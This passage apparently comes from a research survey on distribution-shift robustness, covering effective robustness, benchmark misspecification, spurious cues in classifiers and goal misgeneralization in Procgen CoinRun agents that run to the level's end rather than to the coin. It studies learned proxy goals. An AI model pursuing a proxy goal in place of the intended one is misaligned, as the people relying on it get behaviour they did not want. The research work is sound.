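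Techniques that protect classifiers against artificial changes rarely helped with natural ones. Among models outside the standard group, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to fool a particular classifier, it was −0.05. These correlations may be weak partly because the models differed so little on ImageNetV2. Among the more accurate models, the best beat the baseline by about two percentage points, and any correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. The small gain also means that years of work on corruptions and attacks had produced almost no visible benefit on new photographs.

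Performance on some corruptions predicted performance on newly collected photographs better than others did. Models that coped well with brightness changes or one type of blur tended to do better on these photographs, but models trained on brightness changes or blur gained no substantial effective robustness on them.

Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images altered to fool it, shows why both measures are needed. On the two tests with neighboring video frames, adversarially trained models beat the baseline by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points, meaning their answers changed less from frame to frame than their ordinary accuracy would predict. But their ordinary accuracy was so much lower that adversarially trained ResNet-50 models scored an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points below the same network without adversarial training on these tests.

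The one clear case in which training on artificially altered images helped was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories. Combining two methods that distort training images in many ways gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and also improved on its counterpart without adversarial training by 5.7 points. These methods plausibly helped because they make a classifier depend less on fine texture, which paintings and sketches often lack. A technique may therefore help with a new shift when both disturb the same feature.

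Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and even this was unreliable. A model trained on 11,000 categories instead of the usual 1,000 beat the baseline by 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures beat it by 1.5. Of two models trained on the same 300 million Google images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.23. The gains were also small. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

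Taori and colleagues then trained classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, some with as little as one thirty-second of its photographs and others with only 125, 250 or 500 of its categories. Training on smaller subsets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNetV2 unchanged.

ImageNet-A behaved differently from the other test sets. Classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each additional point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Its photographs were selected because one classifier got them wrong, which made the test hard for that classifier and weaker ones, but later models improved on it quickly.

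### Accuracy on the line, and off it

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general the straight-line pattern is, using more than 3,000 models on small everyday pictures, satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other kinds of data. On many shifts the line fit almost perfectly. For example, it accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models on satellite images from later years. Neural networks and much older methods, such as labeling a picture by its nearest match in the training set, fell on the same line. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it only along the line.

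They offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Suppose the examples of two classes form round clouds in a space with d dimensions, centered on the points μ and −μ, with spread σ. The shift moves the first center to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, moves the second to the mirror-image point, and changes the spread to γσ. A linear classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary. If θ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, also of length 1, its accuracy before the shift is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Substituting the new centers and spread gives

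Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ.

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so θ·Δ is about 1/√d and the last term is close to zero. Every classifier then lies close to the same line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 80% accuracy falls to 72% and one with 90% falls to 82%. These are the baselines in the example above.

The argument assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can be far from linear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. The mazes with the cheese away from the corner are closer to the adversarial case, because they change the feature that a corner-seeking mouse relies on. A regular pattern across shifts that arose independently of any model is therefore weak evidence about a shift that separates a proxy goal from the intended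 one.

The pattern also fails on some shifts that nobody designed to defeat a model, such as the WILDS test of tumor detectors on slides from a new hospital. Classifiers that were about 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at the new one. Averaging results for each type of classifier over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced it substantially but did not eliminate it. Of the results in these comparisons, this one most resembles the identification problem behind goal misgeneralization, because classifiers that were similarly accurate under familiar conditions behaved very differently elsewhere.

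Random noise was another exception. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary pixel noise to small pictures, the line explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures. Their mathematical model predicts this difference, because noise that changes the shape of the clouds of data points, and not just their size, hurts some classifiers more than others, depending on the features they use.

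The effect of pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, varied by dataset. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on satellite images were more accurate than models trained only on satellite images, but stayed on the same line. For wildlife photographs, models with and without pretraining followed different lines. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet may have helped models recognize animals from unfamiliar camera angles, which would not matter for satellite images because they are always taken from directly overhead.

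### Specialized methods and plain training

Most classifiers in the comparisons so far had learned from a single source. In domain generalization, researchers instead train a model on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and test it on a domain not used in training. Many of the methods try to find what stays the same across the training domains. Langosco and colleagues proposed the same strategy for agents, so how well it has worked for classifiers is relevant to goal misgeneralization.

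*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with plain training, which pools all the data and minimizes the average error. The comparison used a new test suite, DomainBed, made from seven datasets, and involved training 45,900 networks. Every method had the same network architecture, data augmentation and tuning effort. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, while the specialized methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. Earlier papers had reported larger advantages, partly because they compared new methods with weak versions of plain training.

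One of the eight, invariant risk minimization, looks for features whose relation to the correct label is the same in every training domain. It averaged 66.0%. Part of the difficulty is choosing the method's settings, as shown by results on an artificial dataset in which the relation between a digit's color and its label changes between domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8% on this dataset and plain training scored 52.0%. When they chose the settings with data from the test domain, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimization could therefore produce a better classifier, but accuracy in the training domains did not reveal which settings produced it. A developer who does not know what the next shift will be must also choose settings without data from it.

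### Large pretrained models

Most of the classifiers in these early studies were trained on ImageNet or similar datasets. CLIP, released in 2021, was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images and did far better on several natural shifts. In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced its robustness to the contents of its training data rather than to the amount, the captions or the training objective. The early finding about varied data thus seemed to hold on a much larger scale.

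If the training data include almost everything on the web, it is hard to find a test that is really new. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage on natural shifts did not extend to other robustness tests, and suggested that the training and test pictures might overlap. Removing duplicates does not guarantee a new test, because a test of sketches could still resemble a million other sketches in the training data.

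Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, addressed this by controlling CLIP's training data. They labeled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers that sorted a much larger collection. They then trained one version of CLIP on 57 million photographs alone and a second on the same number of random web images, of which roughly 8% to 14% were renditions. The first version was slightly more accurate on photographic test sets (39.7% against 37.0%) but much less accurate on renditions (17.8% against 39.6%). Replacing 13 million of the first version's photographs with renditions raised its accuracy on renditions to 40.8% and hardly changed its accuracy on photographs.

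The version trained only on photographs matched ordinary CLIP's effective robustness on natural photographic shifts but lost most of CLIP's advantage on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from training on images in those styles. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the mixture of domains in CLIP's training data and found that variety still helps with domains absent from the training data. However, adding pictures of some categories from a domain did not always help the model recognize other categories in that domain.

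Corruption benchmarks have the same weakness, because the web collections used for training already contain blurry, noisy and badly compressed pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that should be rare even in those collections. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 classifiers on the full set, and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of it. Scores varied widely on the new distortions but clustered near the top on the older corruptions.

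Even one model's robustness varied greatly between distortions. A large CLIP-based classifier correctly sorted 99.8% of the undistorted pictures into 16 broad categories. Its accuracy fell to 88.2% when a checkerboard of light and dark squares covered the picture, and to 24.6% with the stickers. Training on the distortions raised accuracy with the stickers to 67.4%, so the stickers had not hidden all the useful information. Simulated frosted glass, an older corruption, still lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.4% in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026).

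DomainBed's result has changed more. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison on five of the datasets, starting from CLIP. Newer methods clearly beat plain training, mostly because they keep the model close to what it learned in pretraining. To see where the gains came from, the researchers split the test pictures into two groups by how well CLIP had matched each one to its correct label before further training. CLIPood was the best single method in their comparison.

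| Average accuracy on DomainBed (%) | All pictures | Well matched in pretraining | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Plain training | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Plain training made CLIP worse on average, because CLIP lost useful features while fitting the training domains. CLIPood avoided this, but on the poorly matched pictures it was still almost 19 points below a model that had also trained on the test domain, compared with about 6 points on the others. The poorly matched pictures are harder for every model, so pretraining does not explain the whole difference in accuracy between the two groups. The wider gap on these pictures still suggests that the new methods mainly preserve what the model learned in pretraining. *Domain Generalization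 in-the-Wild* (2025) found that training CLIP further on ImageNet similarly lowered its accuracy on datasets that were less like ImageNet.

### Does the early pattern still hold?

In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 methods and models on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Some shifts introduced values of an attribute that were missing in training, such as a new background color. Others made rare values common or broke a correlation between an attribute and the label. Methods that improved accuracy under one type of shift tended to improve it under the others, even when they were designed for only one type. This seems to contradict the conclusion of Taori and colleagues.

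The two findings are compatible because Jeon and colleagues measured gains in accuracy rather than effective robustness. Data augmentation, one of the most successful approaches in their study, also raised accuracy on unshifted data. A method that makes a classifier better at recognizing shapes will help under many shifts, so its gains will look like robustness that transfers. Taori and colleagues controlled for accuracy on unshifted data before they compared corruptions with natural shifts, and they found little remaining correlation.

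Their results for large pretrained models also depend heavily on the choice of test. Without further training, CLIP, GPT-4o and five other models averaged 82.3% on datasets with simple, controlled shifts but 32.2% on wildlife photographs, satellite images and tumor slides. The comparison puts these models at a disadvantage because they had no training on the specialized tasks. GPT-4o correctly identified animals in about 52% of the wildlife photographs but did little better than chance on the tumor slides.

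Studies that control for accuracy on ordinary images still find that it accounts for much of the apparent robustness. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark with gradually stronger shifts, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but model size no longer made a difference once the analysis included this control.

However, the training method can also matter. Most classifiers learn to tell categories apart directly. A generative classifier instead learns what the pictures in each category look like, and picks the category that makes a new picture most likely. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compared the two types on five benchmarks. The generative classifiers were more accurate after the shift on all five, and on some they did better than their ordinary accuracy would predict, based on the trend among the other classifiers. This is an exception to the early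 finding that only more varied data helped, but it does not show how far the effect extends to the largest models.

The standard tests are becoming less informative as models improve. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, describes two of DomainBed's datasets as nearly saturated, with little room left for the best methods to improve. Researchers still use ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, as in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). Tests on tasks other than classification are less common, according to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026).

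### The same score for different reasons

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people on their distorted pictures under laboratory conditions. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on most distortions, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead. But *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people often still do better than models when strong filtering removes the fine detail from a picture.

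The models reached these scores by seeing differently from people. Agreement between the models' mistakes and people's ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means that the mistakes overlap only by chance and 1 means that they occur on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues think the models combine many cues, probably including background pixels. Having several cues makes a classifier robust because it can fall back on others when a distortion destroys one, but it does not ensure that the classifier relies mainly on the object.

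All of these tests measure the accuracy of labels, not goals. Suppose two classifiers recognize cows equally well in ordinary photographs, and each loses ten percentage points of accuracy on a new test set. One makes its additional mistakes on blurry pictures, and the other on pictures of cows on beaches, because it relies on grass. They have the same effective robustness, but only the second has learned a misleading cue, which is the closest that a classifier comes to a proxy goal. If the new test set had no beaches, the second classifier might score higher than the first, and critics have raised this weakness about several popular benchmarks. A developer who chooses the classifier with the best score under such a shift will usually get the one with the best ordinary accuracy, but still won't know whether it relies on the cow or the grass.

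## Tests in which a misleading cue stops working

To test whether a classifier relies on the cow or the grass, researchers need pictures in which the two point to different answers. One of the simplest datasets of this kind is Colored MNIST, a set of artificially colored handwritten digits. In the version in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Each digit is red or green, and during training the color usually matches the class. For example, most low digits might be red and most high ones green. The color matches the class for 90% of the digits in one half of the training data and 80% in the other half, but for only 10% of the test digits.

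A classifier that used only color would be right on 85% of the training digits and 10% of the test digits. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way averaged 27.2% on the test digits, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Blur and noise remove information, which tends to push accuracy toward 50%. Accuracy falls far below 50% only when a classifier consistently uses a feature that now indicates the wrong class.

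Strengthening a misleading cue raises a classifier's accuracy before the shift but lowers it afterward. In a similar task, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) increased the share of training examples in which color matched the class from 50% to 98%. Training accuracy rose toward 99%, while accuracy on data with the color reversed fell to 14%. A predictor that could use only shape stayed near 85% on both.

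Testing on a new domain does not reveal a model's reliance on a misleading cue if the cue still works there. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods stayed accurate in two domains of Colored MNIST where color usually matched the class and failed in a third where the match was usually reversed. The accuracy gap between the worst domain and the typical one stayed wide when a fourth domain with the usual match was added, but became much smaller when the added domain had the colors reversed.

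### Why networks rely on cues they do not need

If shape always determined the class and color matched the class only 90% of the time, a classifier could ignore color without losing accuracy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why networks rely on such cues anyway. Earlier explanations assumed either that the reliable features were imperfect, so the cue added information, or that the cue was easier to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues ruled out both by studying tasks in which the reliable features fully determine the class, a simple boundary separates the classes, and the cue is sometimes wrong.

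They analyzed linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results to get a score. With enough training, such a classifier approaches the max-margin solution, meaning the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favor of its correct class. The cue is either +1 or −1, and it agrees with the class for most examples and contradicts it for the rest.

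If there are only four distinct examples (a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand), the max-margin classifier ignores the background. But with real images, fitting more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger set contains more unusual ones. Using the reliable features to fit only the minority of images whose background is misleading therefore takes much smaller weights than using them to fit every image. A classifier can keep its weights small by using the background for the majority and relying on the reliable features mainly for the exceptions.

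Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority with the reliable features, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples that way. The weight c on the cue then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ c ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, c is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue lowers an example's score by 2c, which is at least 1.2, so an example that scored exactly 1 in training scores −0.2 or less and the classifier gets it wrong. If r is 0.8, c is at most 0.25, and the same example keeps a score of at least 0.5. As exceptions become rarer, r shrinks toward zero, so the classifier relies more heavily on a stronger cue.

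This classifier is right on every training example, including the exceptions, whereas the mouse's habit of heading for the corner could persist only because training allowed a small loss. Perfect performance on a few training cases that separate the cue from the reliable feature therefore does not show that a model will handle new cases of that kind.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adds a second reason. It adjusts the weights in small steps, and at the start all examples influence them about equally. If the cue agrees with the class in a fraction p of the examples, its weight initially grows in proportion to p − (1 − p), which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. Later steps can undo this growth, but they become smaller as the classifier fits the data better. The cue's influence relative to the reliable features fades roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving the influence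 left after a thousand steps would require training for about a million.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image in a dataset, one with a cue that agreed with the class and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, but neural networks trained with them were more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained without them.

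Their proofs cover only linear classifiers on simple tasks, and their other experiments suggest that real networks can fail in more ways. In one experiment, they tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a few green, with no correlation between tint and animal. A network's accuracy still fell by at least 20% when all the test pictures were green, a drop that looking only for visible correlations with the label would not have predicted.

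### What ordinary benchmarks leave out

Such cues also occur in unedited data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the X-rays showing a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who have not yet been treated. Testing it at another hospital would not expose the mistake if most patients with collapsed lungs there already had tubes.

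Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on misleading cues. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on it. They show that under these conditions, the straight-line relation across models between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data disappears. A strong positive relation is therefore a sign that a benchmark does not test reliance on misleading cues.

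A small example shows how far a cue has to shift before relying on it does harm. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, generated an outcome

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is a cause of the outcome, r is a set of other features, and s controls how those features relate to the outcome. They set s to 1 in training and compared a predictor that used only x with one that used everything. The full predictor won when s stayed at 1 and lost when s changed to −1.

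If x and r are independent and the cue only partly weakens, then apart from noise, the full predictor's error is (1 − s)(b·r) in absolute size, and the error of the predictor using only x is s(b·r). The full predictor is better whenever s is above one half. If the cue loses 40% of its strength (s = 0.6), both predictors make errors, but the one that relies on the cue still scores higher, so a benchmark with this shift would reward the reliance it was supposed to detect.

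*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audited widely used datasets from the DomainBed and WILDS collections and found that most showed a strong positive relation between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. It recommends that researchers prioritize benchmarks without this relation and look for events that break correlations naturally, such as a pandemic. However, the absence of a linear relation does not prove that a misleading cue is present, because pixel noise also broke the relation in experiments by Miller and colleagues without reversing any cue.

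Average accuracy can hide reliance on a cue even when the test data include cases that would expose it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) trained text classifiers on data in which a cue involving actors correlated with the label. Ordinary training was 87.0% accurate when the cue agreed with the label, 75.9% on clean examples and 57.4% when the cue contradicted the label. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features with a stable relation to the label, scored 72.6%, 71.6% and 67.1% on the same three conditions. Ordinary training has the higher average (73.4% against 70.4%), although its results depend far more on the cue.

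Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden cases in existing benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used their method, OODSelect, to search for a subset of a chosen size on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. The method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the correlation between the two accuracies as negative as possible. The researchers chose the subset using some models and checked it on others.

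On chest X-rays from a hospital system not used in training, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test data | Examples | Largest subset with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
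| Online comments, different demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumor slides, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Object photographs, new collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumor slides, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

A correlation can be negative on most of a dataset and still be strongly positive overall. For example, if one model beats another by 20 points on 23% of the images and trails it by 2 points on the rest, it is still ahead by about 3 points on average.

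The search for negative correlations might have found them by chance or by picking out the hardest examples. Salaudeen and colleagues found that random subsets kept the positive correlation, while the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. When they chose subsets with one family of network architectures and checked them with another, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusions held. In the wildlife data, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while daylight pictures of bobcats in the center of the frame were among those left out.

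These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but they do not identify the cues. Only the X-ray dataset had detailed patient records, and even the clearest differences there were modest. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, for example, applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. A hospital that labeled some conditions differently could also produce a negative correlation, because the predictions of a model that had learned the original labels well would match the new ones less often.

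### When higher ordinary accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy

Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data are sometimes negatively related, even without any search for special examples. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the WILDS tumor slides, the dataset on which similarly accurate classifiers had varied so much at a new hospital. They produced 1,000 classifiers by retraining only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, varying the random starting point and stopping after one to ten passes through the data. Among classifiers built from the same pretrained network, those that were more accurate at familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one.

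The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other, which produced a much wider range of ordinary accuracy. As ordinary accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. This suggests that past a certain point the classifiers gained ordinary accuracy from features that did not carry over to the new hospital.

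Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier comparisons could have missed the negative relation. When they plotted only the classifiers that had completed all ten passes and put all ten networks on one graph, the relation vanished, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ordinary accuracy and very different shifted accuracy. They found negative relations to varying extents on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, in which researchers pasted pictures of land birds and water birds onto backgrounds that usually match the bird's habitat.

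This evidence shows that a developer who always keeps the version with the highest accuracy on ordinary test data may discard the one that would do best after the shift. Much of it compares stages of training and variants of one network, so it does not show that more capable models generally rely more on misleading cues.

Wrong training labels can also reverse the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Colored MNIST until the networks fit every training label. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were wrong. The researchers repeated the experiment with more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region correlated with the label, adding label noise with a probability of one half. The relation was negative for models that fit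 all the noisy labels. When training stopped earlier, it was still positive, though weaker than without noise.

To fit a wrong label, a network must use details unrelated to the task, and those details can change after a shift. In a simplified linear version of the experiment with some wrong labels, more data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift, because the number of wrong labels to memorize grew with the dataset.

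With correct labels, the relation stayed positive in these experiments despite a misleading cue. This does not contradict the conditions in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, because the Colored MNIST test weakened the cue without reversing it. The role of label noise also limits the comparison with goal misgeneralization, which by definition occurs with a correct training reward.

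### Disagreement among tests of misleading cues

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that training methods that do well on one test of resistance to misleading cues often do not do well on others. This suggests that such resistance is not a single general property. They examined published results for 22 methods on benchmarks that report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as water birds on land. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and scores on the two correlated negatively.

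They suggest that a useful benchmark should pass three checks. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with those that pose a similar problem. To compare problems, they train one model normally and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which makes relying on the cue less profitable. They then calculate

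K = log (P_reweighted / P_ordinary),

where each P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct labels of the worst group. A large K means that the cue is a major source of difficulty.

K was 2.39 for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. Models do badly on NICO++, with an average worst-group accuracy of 37.8%, but apparently not because of the cue that defines its groups. A benchmark of ImageNet pictures with varying backgrounds failed all three checks. Bell and colleagues advise developers to pick the benchmark whose K is closest to that of their own data instead of averaging over all the benchmarks. K also depends on the model, so a dataset that tests one network's reliance on a cue can be a poor test for a network that cannot detect the cue.

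The cues in these benchmarks may also be unusually easy to handle. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) notes that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have simple cues that shift strongly, which favors methods designed to remove them. The shifts in collections such as DomainBed are more subtle and involve many features at once. A model's success at ignoring a color or a background is therefore limited evidence that it would ignore cues nobody has identified.

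Strong misleading cues also interfere with forecasts of robustness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluated algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data without using the correct labels. The algorithms failed on datasets that combined groups with a strong misleading cue, but not when the researchers formed groups without such a cue.

### The case for ordinary benchmarks

Benchmarks in which cues keep working may fairly represent what most models encounter in use. In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt compared predictors that used only features thought to cause an outcome, such as income or voting, with predictors that used every available feature. The predictors that used every feature consistently did better in new domains.

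Machlanski and colleagues reply that these datasets hardly tested the advantage of causal features, because many of the other features kept a stable relation to the outcome while several of the supposedly causal ones did not. But they accept that a feature can be useful without being a cause. Symptoms do not cause an illness, for example, but a doctor who ignored them would make worse diagnoses. A correlation that would fail in some conceivable environment may still hold everywhere people use the model.

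On this view, a strong relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is good news, and a developer who wants the most correct answers should choose the more accurate model. Salaudeen and colleagues object that a cue can work for the population as a whole while harming particular groups, such as patients with certain conditions. Existing benchmarks contain only the shifts that researchers happened to collect, so they cannot show how often this will matter in deployment. They are a reasonable guide to average accuracy under similar shifts, but a developer who worries about a rare but serious failure needs a test that deliberately includes it.

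### Misleading cues and proxy goals

Systems learn to rely on misleading cues and to pursue proxy goals because training leaves open which of two features they should follow. The review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces many such failures to training tasks that only stand in for what people want, and notes that they occur in reinforcement learning as well as classification. The remedies also depend on similar assumptions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares its method's need for a correct reward with the assumptions behind work on misleading cues.

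The main difference, which Langosco and colleagues raised, is that a classifier's capability is hard to separate from its goal. If a Colored MNIST classifier sorts digits by color, we can describe it as a bad classifier of digits or an excellent classifier of colors, and its behavior fits both descriptions equally well. The mouse's skill at finding routes, by contrast, would help it reach either the corner or the cheese, so we can check whether the mouse still has the skill and, separately, which of the two it uses the skill to reach.

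An agent can also rely on a misleading cue without having a proxy goal. Suppose the mouse learned to recognize openings by the color of the floor. If a test changed the floor color, the mouse would bump into walls on its way to the cheese, which is a capability failure. The test would measure the mouse's reliance on the cue, but it would provide little evidence of whether the mouse was after the cheese or the corner.

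Most robustness tests therefore provide little direct evidence about goal misgeneralization, because a model can do well on them while following a cue that still works. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which the new data have features missing from training, from correlation shift, in which the relation between features and labels changes. It classifies datasets of different artistic styles as diversity shift and Colored MNIST as correlation shift. Only correlation shifts directly put one learned predictor in conflict with another.

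Even a correlation shift is informative only if relying on the cue becomes a disadvantage and the intended feature stays visible, so that the model could still succeed. Researchers also need to report accuracy separately for cases where the cue and the intended feature disagree. Colored MNIST with reversed colors meets these conditions, as does the group of water birds on land in Waterbirds. For an agent, the cue must also have predicted reward in training, and researchers have to check that an agent that fails to pursue the intended goal can still reach it.

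A good score on such a test would be evidence about the particular cue or proxy that the test separates from the intended feature. The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ is a reason to test other cues before extending that evidence to them. Extending it from a classifier's cues to an agent's goals requires a further assumption that none of these datasets can test.

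## Game-playing agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

Games avoid the main difficulty with classifiers because an agent's skill at moving through a game is separate from the destination it pursues. Langosco and colleagues ran their experiments on Procgen, a suite of simple video games with program-generated levels. Because the levels keep changing, an agent has to learn skills that work in new layouts to do well, rather than memorize a few. The agents saw only screen pixels and usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

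In each game, Langosco and colleagues paired the reward with another feature during training, then separated the two in a test.

### A coin at the end of every level

In the game CoinRun, agents earn 10 points for getting the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. During training, the coin always lay against a wall at the right end of the level. When researchers placed the coin at random in the test, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles and ran to the right end.

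An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible. Their agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so they may not have ignored the coin completely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random initializations. Their agents scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

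Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of the levels made the failure much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further. Layouts and enemies had also varied in the other levels, but that variation alone had not led the agents to seek the coin. In the terms of Theorem 1, putting the coin in the middle of a level creates a distinguishing level, while adding a new obstacle does not. The coin doesn't have to appear in every position during training. When Shah and colleagues placed it at random within the last 20% of the level, their agents learned to collect it anywhere.

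*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, gives an earlier account of these experiments. One reader, Adam Shimi, noted that moving the coin in 2% of levels had cut the failure rate to about a third. He also noticed that capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, became more frequent as the coin moved more often. He guessed that the agents had learned that running right was not enough before they could do anything more complicated. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and the researchers counted capability failures on the training levels, not after a shift. Still, the same change to training made agents better at pursuing the intended goal and more likely to die or get stuck.

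"Run to the end of the level" is only a rough description of what the agents learned. Their network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the next move and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

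This suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, so the researchers tested it by letting the agent pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent kept going right and out the other side, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

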